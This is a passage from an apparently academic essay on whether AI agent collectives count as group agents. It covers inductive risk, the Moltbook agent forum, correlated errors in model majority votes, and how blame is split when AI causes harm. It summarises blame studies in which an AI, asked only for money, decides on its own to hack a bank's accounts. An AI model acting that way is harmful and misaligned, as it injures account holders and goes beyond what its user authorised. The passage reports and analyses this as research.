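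Who bears a cost affects whether anyone counts it. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that institutions count the harms of seeing human qualities in chatbots but leave out the harms of dismissing users' own accounts of their experience. They say these neglected harms fall disproportionately on neurodivergent people, people in crisis and others who use chatbots in unusual ways. On their view, the supposed asymmetry between the errors reflects what the institutions chose to count. They don't estimate the neglected harms, so their argument doesn't show which error does more harm. It does show that a comparison can go wrong by leaving some harms out, as the manufacturer's would if it left the suppliers' losses out of U.

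In the debate about AI sentience, the costs fall on different groups again. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that people who wrongly believe AIs to be sentient may divert time and money from humans and animals, or oppose safety measures as "brainwashing". Humans and animals bear those costs. If AIs were sentient, they would presumably bear much of the cost of being thought non-sentient. Neither set of costs belongs in the purchasing calculation, because a group agent in List's sense need not feel anything.

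### Inductive risk

If a researcher estimates p by studying the committee and the manager acts on the findings, it is unclear which of them should weigh the costs of error. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as "inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid weighing the costs of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

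Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same problem at earlier stages of research, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. One of her examples is testing on laboratory animals whether chemicals called dioxins cause cancer. If researchers set a stricter standard of statistical significance, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. They can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one with more animals. Similarly, a researcher who demands very strong evidence before calling a collective a group agent accepts more under-attribution to get less over-attribution, perhaps without having considered how bad either error would be.

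Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used, so the cost of wrongly accepting it is undefined until somebody names an action. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe for every use would serve either the doctor or the vet badly.

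Rudner had anticipated this move. He argues that to report that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answers that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. This leaves it rather unclear what scientists are doing when they report a probability. Jeffrey concedes that such difficulties may be fatal to his own picture of science, but maintains that they would not save Rudner's.

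Douglas also has two practical objections to leaving the users of science to weigh the costs of error. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. And a reported result depends on many earlier choices that its users never see.

The dispute is still open. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds alone. They think bringing in social values would encourage wishful thinking and make agreement harder, because people disagree about values too.

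For AI collectives, Jeffrey's advice seems right but incomplete. A researcher who told both the manager and the auditor that the committee "is not a group agent" would lead the manager to skip monitoring that is well worth doing. A researcher who reported 0.3 would serve both. But Douglas's point about hidden choices matters a great deal here, because an estimate of group agency depends on where the researcher drew the boundary, which goal they tested for and which baseline they used. If another reasonable set of choices would have given 0.05, the manager needs to know, because 0.05 is below the threshold for monitoring.

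### Error management and hyperactive agency detection

People may already be biased when they make these decisions. Haselton and Nettle defend error management theory, which holds that if one kind of mistake regularly did more harm than the other during our evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. Suppose an animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick. It loses 1 unit of energy if it flees from a stick and 50 if it stays near a snake. It should therefore flee whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or about 2%. If sticks are nine times as common as snakes, the animal should flee even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like what it sees. Engineers design smoke detectors on the same principle, accepting false alarms to avoid missing a fire.

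The bias can also run the other way. Haselton and Nettle argue that women have lost more by trusting a man who later deserted them than by doubting one who would have stayed, so they predict that women will tend to underestimate men's commitment.

The theory suggests that people tend to see too many agents. *Religion and Morality* traces the idea to Stewart Guthrie, who argued that our ancestors lost more by mistaking a predator for a rustling tree than by making the opposite mistake. Justin Barrett named the resulting mechanism the hyperactive agency detection device, and some researchers have used it to explain belief in gods and spirits. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* proposes that the same mechanism draws AI ethicists' attention to AI systems.

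McKay and Efferson point out that unequal costs justify cautious behaviour but don't by themselves justify inaccurate beliefs. An animal that correctly put the chance of a snake at 3% would still do best to flee. To explain biased perception, error management theory must also assume that something prevents animals from forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. Similarly, the manager can monitor the file without believing that the committee is an agent. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, calls this attitude acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise for practical reasons without judging it to be true.

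Experiments have also given the hypothesis little support. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, showed 74 people short animations of moving dots. In half of the animations, 12 dots traced the joints of a walking person, and in the other half the same dots were scrambled. The researchers added between 24 and 192 more dots as visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25% did.

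The participants became more inclined to answer "no" as the noise increased. If people over-detect agents when they can't see clearly, more noise should have led to more reports of walkers. The group that expected many walkers answered "yes" more readily, and the gap was widest at the highest level of noise. Belief in the supernatural did not predict a general tendency to answer "yes". *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* describes an earlier experiment at a paranormal fair, in which people sorted ambiguous pictures into faces and houses. Believers showed no bias towards agents, but sceptics were biased towards seeing houses.

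A defender of the hypothesis could fairly reply that missing a dot walker is harmless, so these tasks never engaged a mechanism for avoiding predators. But then the hypothesis gives little reason to expect over-detection in an office either. If expectations matter more than an inborn bias, calling a product a "team" or a "society" may encourage over-attribution more than the product's behavior does. However, the experiments tested perception of bodies and faces, and judgments about software could work differently.

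Even if our ancestors benefited from over-detecting agents, we might not. Jumping away from a stick takes a moment, but accepting a bad excuse from a firm can leave a supplier without redress. With O = 9 and U = 1, a habit of seeing agents everywhere pushes the auditor towards the more expensive mistake. The cues have also changed. A mechanism that responds to faces and sudden movement would not react to a shared file, so it could miss the record-keeping committee while making a chatbot with a friendly face seem like somebody.

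### What the formula leaves out

The manager may have no good basis for choosing any particular value of p, but a range is sometimes enough. If p is between 0.2 and 0.6, the manager should still monitor and the auditor should still reject the excuse. If p could be between 0.05 and 0.4, the manager can't use the formula to decide whether to monitor.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases with no usable probabilities. Under this rule, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of monitoring costs 1 and the worst outcome of not monitoring costs 9, so the rule selects monitoring. But it would give the same result even if the chance of group agency were one in a million. Jeffrey objects that minimax treats nature as an opponent that picks whatever would hurt us most. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but says we lack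 an account of when it is.

The formula also treats the probability and the costs as independent, which they may not be. A committee with a long memory and broad powers is probably more likely to be a group agent than a simple committee is, and it can also do more damage if nobody monitors it. A value of U averaged over simple committees would therefore be too low for the committees most likely to need monitoring.

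Costs can also be hard to put on one scale. O might consist of wages, while U includes unfair treatment of a supplier. At p = 0.3, monitoring is the better choice whenever U is more than 7/3 times O, so the manager does not need an exact ratio and can simply judge whether an unnoticed group agent would be at least two and a half times as bad as some wasted reading. People who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on that. When they don't, more arithmetic is unlikely to help. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

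The formula is least reliable when a mistake could be catastrophic. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. If U has no upper limit, the threshold approaches zero, and even a negligible chance of group agency would justify any finite expense. Hardly anyone would run a firm that way, but the formula sets no limit on the spending.

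Rare disasters make the average loss hard to estimate from experience, even when losses are limited. Suppose 99% of unnoticed group agents cost the firm 1 and the remaining 1% cost it 801. The average is 9, the figure used for monitoring above. A firm that had overlooked 50 group agents would still have about a 60% chance of never having seen the large loss. In that case, its manager would estimate U at 1 from the firm's own records, set the threshold at 0.5, and decide not to monitor at p = 0.3.

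## Over-attribution, anthropomorphism and misplaced trust

How much harm over-attribution does in practice depends on how easily people come to see a group mind where there is none, and on what they then believe or do because of it. Hypothetical figures can illustrate how the harms of over-attribution and under-attribution compare in principle, but they can't establish how large those harms are in practice.

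### From messages to a group mind

Most people encounter AI collectives through text. An agent writes "I have been thinking about my memory", and the reader supposes that somebody has been thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls this linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, fluent and responsive language came only from people, so coherent text that refers to its own author suggests a mind even to readers who know a program produced it. Grammar may strengthen the impression, since we tend to treat the subjects of verbs such as "say" as intentional speakers. The impression is sometimes right, but it can be just as strong when there is little evidence for it.

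The reader may then notice that the agents seem to act together. People readily find relationships between things. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Hundreds of agents that bring up the same subject in the same week can look like a movement even if the group has no goal of its own. They may write alike because they run on similar models, follow the same instructions or belong to the same person.

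Once a journalist has called the agents a "society", it is easy to go from "many agents wrote about religion" to "the society founded a religion". The second claim is about the collective, but the evidence only shows what its members did.

The psychological evidence for this account mostly concerns single chatbots and moving shapes. The account plausibly extends to groups of agents, and one large case illustrates the whole inference.

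### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Humans could read it, but only their AI agents could post. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that periodically wakes an agent to check the site and decide whether to post. Within days, agents had discussed their own consciousness, announced a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) reports that Elon Musk saw this as the early stages of the singularity, and that the price of a cryptocurrency token rose by 1,800%. Li attributes the rally to belief in machine sentience, although some buyers may only have been betting on other buyers' excitement.

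The agents on Moltbook were less autonomous than they looked. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's 1.5 million claimed agents, and the news site 404 Media found that a human could post directly as any of them. Owners also shape their agents in ordinary use. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which an owner sets out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some of the apparent coordination came from the site itself. In the first few days, about 17% of posts referred to "my human" or something similar, and the same language appears in the instructions that Moltbook gave its agents.

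### Posting times as evidence of autonomy

Ning Li tried to separate the agents that acted on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied using the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

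The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but the method needs at least five posts per agent, which excluded 82% of them. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. These percentages therefore describe only the busier agents.

Evenly spaced posts are also an uncertain guide to autonomy. If an agent posts at a random half of its scheduled checks, without human interference, its coefficient of variation will be about 0.71, and Li's method would classify it as unclear. More frequent checks make the problem worse. Li assumes at least four hours between checks, but The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that Zenity Labs found a 30-minute cycle. An agent that checked every half hour and posted at random about twice a day, with no human involved, would score 0.98, just below the threshold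 for "human-influenced".

The method can also misclassify human-directed posting as autonomous, because a person can schedule a script to post spam every four hours. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied 30,076 Moltbook agents that posted on a regular schedule and interviewed 11 owners. All 11 had configured their agents themselves and given them guidance or source material, so regular posting doesn't rule out a good deal of human direction.

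Li had no agents known to be autonomous to check the labels against, and irregular timing did not correlate with promotional wording or the owners' profiles. The main check used a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as confirmation that human-run agents returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before the humans did. These explanations conflict, and the validation depends on which group returned first.

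Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including the religion and the manifestos, started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because timing was available for only four of the six originators. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four will contain no autonomous agents just over half the time. The fall in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, is stronger evidence, although interest might have faded anyway.

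There is plenty of evidence that humans directed activity on Moltbook, but 15.3% is not a good estimate of how much of the activity was independent. It also doesn't measure group agency, because the site could still have been an aggregate of individual agents even if all of them had acted without prompting.

### Social content and mutual influence

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over the first nine days and found little reciprocal interaction. Of all comments, 88.8% replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. A keyword search also turned up nearly 100,000 mentions each of governance and the economy, and 50 communities devoted to religion. These results could look like the beginnings of a civilisation, but mentions of governance don't show that the agents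 had formed a government.

Other studies differ on the details but also find that reciprocity was low and deep threads were rare. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put reciprocity at 2.9% over the first month, and Ning Li put it at 1.09%, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Zhang and colleagues found no thread more than four replies deep, whereas *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found some that reached 31 levels in almost the same period. The four-reply limit probably came from the way Zhang and colleagues' dataset was put together, but deep threads were rare in both datasets. The pattern also lasted beyond the opening weeks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) followed Moltbook until the end of July and compared it with Reddit at a similar stage in 2008. It was much more common on Moltbook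 for an agent to comment on two others who neither replied nor interacted with each other.

Agents that rarely reply to each other might still be influenced by what they read. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for this in two ways. They checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved towards its earlier posts that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly, and compared the result with the same data after shuffling the scores. They also checked whether commenting on a post brought an agent's later posts closer to it, using random posts from the same day as the comparison. Neither effect differed clearly from its baseline. They then planted 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts. According to The Decoder, only 15 drew comments, and only five of those led to a mention of a user or post, usually an invalid one.

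Some evidence conflicts with the null result. Feng and colleagues found that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that their later posts drifted from their stated personas. This is partly compatible with the null result, because an agent can post more without moving towards what was popular. It could also be an effect of timing, if most of the site's votes came early. A second finding shows more clearly that at least some agents were reacting to what others did. When automated token-trading messages flooded the site, agents in unrelated communities objected, and about a third of the 886 posts that discussed the flood were complaints.

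De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the same statistical patterns as in human online communities. For example, a few agents do most of the posting, and attention to a post decays in a similar way. This helps correct the claim that Moltbook is nothing like a human forum, but it isn't evidence of a group mind, because human forums generally aren't group agents either.

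Low reciprocity is stronger evidence against calling Moltbook a society than against calling it an agent, because the parts of an agent need not converse, as with the actor and the critic. The lack of a shared memory matters more, and Li, Li and Zhou found little sign of anything that works as one, the way the purchasing committee's file does. On present evidence, Moltbook as a whole is an aggregate.

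Owners, rather than the agents themselves, tightly coordinated some of the activity. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Ning Li's early data, and when several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that one operation had posted the same token-trading message 2,411 times under 136 names.

### Majority votes and shared errors

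A reader who mistook those 136 names for 136 independent opinions would be far too confident in whatever they agreed on. This overconfidence can also arise when nobody intends to deceive, because separate agents can make the same errors.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

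10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five agents, each right 70% of the time, always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time and the vote adds nothing. A unanimous result is even more misleading, because the reader sees the same 5–0 vote whether or not the agents are independent. Five independent agents all agree only about 17% of the time, but when they do, they are right 98.6% of the time, compared with 70% for five agents that always agree.

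The table also includes two intermediate cases, in which the five share a single answer on some questions and answer the rest independently.

| Questions on which all five share one answer | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A little sharing barely affects the majority vote but makes unanimity a much weaker sign that the answer is right. In the 50% case, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a split one, because most unanimous verdicts come from a shared answer. A split shows that the agents answered independently, and the majority is then right about 81% of the time.

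Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and more than 99% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so a collective of better models won't necessarily have more independent members.

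*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong. Weak members can pull a vote below the best member even when errors are independent, but a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 70% of the time, would have been right about 95% of the time.

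The 87% covers only the questions that all the models missed, so it is not the share of all their errors on which they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure, which divides the cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 30 questions out of 100, including 20 that both miss, and give the same wrong answer on 18 of those 20. They agree on 90% of the questions they both missed, but on only 45% of the 40 questions that at least one of them missed.

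Asking one model repeatedly gives even less protection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four missed six of them. The sample is too small to show how far this overlap exceeds chance. But when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it across runs. A user who polled ten copies of either model would have become more confident in the mistake.

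The purchasing manager can check for this problem without settling whether the committee is an agent. If A, B and C are copies of one model, the manager can look at past orders with known outcomes and count how often, when one member was wrong, the others were wrong too. If they nearly always were, a 3–0 vote deserves about as much trust as one member's opinion. Giving the members different information about suppliers would probably help more than adding a fourth copy.

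Over-attribution causes only some of this misplaced trust. A manager may know that the tallying committee has no mind of its own and still count three copies as three independent witnesses. Thinking of the copies as one agent might even help, because the manager would then be less likely to treat their agreement as extra evidence. But a manager may also suppose that the committee has weighed its members' reasons against each other, or has learned from its past mistakes, and therefore check its orders less. Over-attribution causes this additional trust, which is the only part that belongs in O.

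### Human-like cues and overtrust

Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability justifies. An experiment that finds increased trust does not by itself show overtrust, because people may have trusted the system too little to begin with.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2023 one in five US adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. The survey asked about AI in general, not about collectives, and believing that a system has feelings is different from relying on its answers. Research on social responses to computers also suggests that people apply habits such as politeness to a machine without believing that it has a mind. A warning that "this system is not a person" might therefore correct the belief without changing the behaviour.

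The effects of human-like design vary. Anthis and colleagues review earlier research in which such design often goes with greater trust and engagement, but can also create unrealistic expectations, and something that looks almost human can put people off. In driving simulators, human-like cues changed what people believed about a system's performance. In another experiment, 167 students watched either a human or a robot ask them to sign a petition for robot rights, and who asked made no difference to their responses.

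Culture also affects which mental qualities people attribute to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes work by Spatola and colleagues, who asked people to judge different interpretations of scenes between humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were readier to attribute thought to the robot, but not emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed. The same cue may lead one audience to credit a machine with good judgment and another to credit it with feelings, and only good judgment is an obvious reason to rely on its advice.

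These results suggest that human-like cues can raise trust, sometimes too far. They mostly concern one person interacting with one chatbot or robot. The findings on fluent language should apply fairly well to collectives, because people still read the members' messages one at a time. It is less clear which agents people will trust. If an orchestrator writes a friendly summary of what its team found, a reader may trust the orchestrator, the team or both.

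Collectives can also gain trust through agreement among their members, which a single chatbot cannot. To measure this effect, an experimenter could show people the same answers, some of them wrong, and describe them as coming from one agent, five copies of one agent, or five agents built by different companies. Half the participants would see the five called a "committee" and half would see them called a "batch of outputs". If people accepted more wrong answers from five copies than from one agent, they would be giving the copies' agreement too much weight. If they accepted more from the "committee" than from the "batch", the label would be causing overtrust.

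## Over-attribution and human accountability

People who see a mind in a collective may also blame it when something goes wrong. When the purchasing committee drops a supplier without good reason and the manufacturer replies that "the system decided", the manufacturer is inviting the supplier to blame the committee instead of its staff. The fear is that nobody will then answer for the harm. Written out in full, this dilution argument runs:

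1. People call the collective an agent.
2. An agent can own its acts, meaning that it can be responsible for them.
3. The more responsibility the collective has, the less its makers and users have.
4. The collective cannot pay compensation or suffer a penalty.
5. So nobody answers for some or all of the harm.

The conclusion describes a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when something that is only a minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who did it would have been responsible. Floods and landslides don't count because they aren't even minimal agents. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, treats a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility seems called for and how much we can justifiably assign, so there can be a gap even when several people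 are partly responsible.

Calling the committee an agent cannot create a gap in this sense, because whether the manager was careless depends on what the manager knew and did, and a later description changes neither. But the description can change whom the supplier complains to, whom the auditor questions and who ends up paying. The dilution argument is therefore more plausible as a claim that, in practice, people avoid answering for a harm because others have accepted a mistaken description. That danger is why the threshold for accepting the manufacturer's excuse was set as high as 0.9. A similar choice, between blaming a collective and blaming the company that runs it, arose in a 2026 dispute over OpenAI's agents.

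People do call collectives agents, as the reaction to Moltbook showed. The rest of the argument is more doubtful.

### From agency to responsibility

An agent is not necessarily responsible for what it does, because it may not meet List's further conditions for responsibility, such as being able to judge whether a choice is wrong. A firm can meet them. Its compliance department or ethics committee can judge a plan to be wrong and stop it. Outsiders can also challenge the firm with reasons and get reasons back, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable".

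Language models make this harder to assess because they can always produce reasons. If the supplier asked the record-keeping committee for an explanation, any member could write a fluent one. A better test is whether the file and the committee's later orders change after the supplier proves that a finding in the file is false. If neither changes, the explanation had little to do with how the committee decides.

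List nevertheless argues that artificial systems might one day qualify as responsible agents. On this view, a firm is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so corporate responsibility is an existing case of AI responsibility. List does not base this argument on the need to fill responsibility gaps, since a hurricane that does enormous damage is not responsible for it, even if hardly any person is either.

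Even if an AI system were itself responsible, List would still hold people responsible to the extent that they knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. The purchasing manager authorised the committee, and whoever wrote the voting rule designed it. But the system might do something we would blame a person for, even if everyone in these roles had been diligent. List compares such a system to an adult whose parents shaped them but are not normally responsible for their actions.

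### Conditions for high-stakes use

To prevent such gaps, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance may have to back up this responsibility, so that somebody can pay fines and compensation. Society must decide which settings count as high-stakes.

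Developers could try to make a system a moral agent by programming moral rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to verify but very hard to write down completely, while training may capture moral judgment better but is harder to check in advance. List also discusses an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal states for investigators, like a flight recorder. Where a system cannot be made a moral agent, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

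Da Silva (2022) objects to both options in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. Requiring moral agency could keep very useful systems off the market. A medical AI that cannot reason about ethics might still diagnose patients more accurately than doctors, and regulators can check its accuracy and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. This seems right, since it is unclear what patients would gain from the machine being capable of moral judgment if its diagnoses are good and somebody is monitoring them.

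The objection to transferring liability is that it creates too much responsibility, since it makes somebody fully liable in cases where supposedly nobody is fully responsible. Da Silva thinks firms are different because their members make them up, some members control them, and people have agreed to take on the legal responsibility. By contrast, the programmers of a medical tool that keeps learning may lose contact with it once it is on sale, and the hospital that buys it may not notice every change. Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which compensates patients without making anyone liable.

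This is less convincing for the purchasing committee. The manufacturer chose to hand its purchasing to AI agents, profits from doing so and can insure itself, whereas the supplier never agreed to the risk. Da Silva considers a related reply, that developers could accept liability in return for permission to build AI, and answers that its most plausible version just applies existing company law. That counts against List's claim to have found a new condition for AI, but it helps the supplier, because the law can already hold the manufacturer liable as a company.

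No-fault insurance is also only a partial remedy, because it would pay the supplier without requiring anyone to explain the decision or apologise for it. *Responsibility Gaps* points out that a payment from someone who is not genuinely responsible may leave the moral gap open. The same survey reports John Danaher's view that some gaps are worth having, because when every option is tragic, handing the choice to a machine may spare people a burden that would do them no good. Dropping a supplier is hardly a tragic choice, so this defence would not help the manufacturer.

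### Full and sole responsibility

The dilution argument also assumes that responsibility is a fixed sum, so the more the committee takes on, the less the humans have. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible and there is no responsibility gap. Responsibility here means answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. In Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault.

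In Kiener's main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with them, and the parents are entitled to ask what happened. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to act on a reason, we still have reason to do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver, the next best thing includes giving an honest account of what happened.

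Many people can be answerable for the same harm caused by AI. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol writes software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. The software's mistake and the poor grip together cause a crash. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, since neither can excuse themselves by pointing to the other. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between full and sole responsibility, and his remark that responsibility is not a pie to cut into slices. The size of someone's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is, but not whether they have one.

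Many philosophers would reject the first step. They hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, which would excuse the unlucky lorry driver. Even if Kiener is right, answerability gives the supplier less than it wants. The manager, the software developer and the designer of the voting rule could all give honest explanations, and the supplier could still be out of pocket. The abundance of answerable people also lets each of them tell the supplier to start with somebody else.

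Company law can hold a company liable without releasing its members from responsibility. List (2019) observes in *Group Responsibility* that many legal systems hold companies liable as well as their individual members, sometimes even under criminal law. If a company has bad safety procedures and one of its managers ignores a warning, the company can be held liable for the procedures and the manager for ignoring the warning.

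Compensation for a given loss is a fixed sum, unlike blame or the duty to explain. If the dropped supplier lost €90,000 and the manufacturer pays all of it, the manager has nothing left to pay.

The law can also hold one party liable in place of another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends company law as a model for AI collectives, and describes it as placing liability on the firm rather than on individual employees. A law that copied only that feature would dilute human accountability in the way critics fear.

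Under Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the law capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a digital version, in which AI agents must have registered capital or insurance. If the purchasing committee had a fund of €20,000 and the manufacturer's liability stopped there, the supplier would be €70,000 short. If the manufacturer stayed liable for the rest, the fund would only make the first €20,000 easier to collect. The cap would therefore cause the shortfall, not the naming of the committee as a party.

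### Experiments on causality and blame

People might treat blame as a fixed sum, even if it isn't one. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Most participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

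The studies varied who decided to hack the bank and who else was involved. The table gives average blame for the main versions of the story.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 86.8 | 47.5 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.8 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses the goal and decides to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 | not mentioned |
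| Roles swapped: AI asks for money, user decides to hack | 93.9 | 25.9 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had neglected safety tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, AI described as two parts | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (tool) | not mentioned |

Blame and causality mostly went to whoever decided to commit the crime. When that was the AI instead of the user, the user's average causality rating fell from 82.0 to 50.9 and the AI's rose from 62.2 to 79.5. Somebody who asks an assistant to "generate money quickly" has done less wrong than somebody who orders it to rob a bank, so this shift is not the dilution warned of in the argument. The user's blame also stayed the same when the AI chose its own goal as well as the means, so making the AI more autonomous did not always reduce it.

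The versions with a developer or a two-part AI are closer to the dilution argument, because the user makes the same request and only the other parties change. Adding the developer lowered the user's blame from 49.7 to 36.4, even though this version also said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly. Describing the AI as a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out lowered the user's blame further, to 28.2. In the versions where the user had ordered the hack, neither change significantly reduced the user's blame.

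Total blame rose with more parties, while the user's blame fell. The average ratings for all parties add up to about 123 for the user and a single AI, 187 when there is also a developer, and 177 when the AI has two parts. People therefore seem to reject the pie model, in which the parties share a fixed amount of blame, but they still blame a person less when there are others to blame.

These comparisons are weaker because they are between separate studies. The later participants were about eight years older on average, and only the earlier version said the user wanted the money for a political campaign. The drop after adding the developer was also barely significant (p = 0.044), although the drop after splitting the AI was much clearer (p < 0.001).

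Participants blamed the user more when the story had one AI than when the AI was split into two parts, which fits poorly with the view that seeing a collective as one agent weakens human accountability. If collectives work the same way, a manager might be blamed less after saying "three AI agents voted on it" than after saying "the committee decided". But a planner and its tool are not much like a committee, and no version of the story changed only whether participants saw the AI as an agent. Carro and Lagnado mention an earlier study by Minjoo Joo that bears more directly on this. It found that perceiving a mind in an AI increased blame for the AI and reduced the human's accountability.

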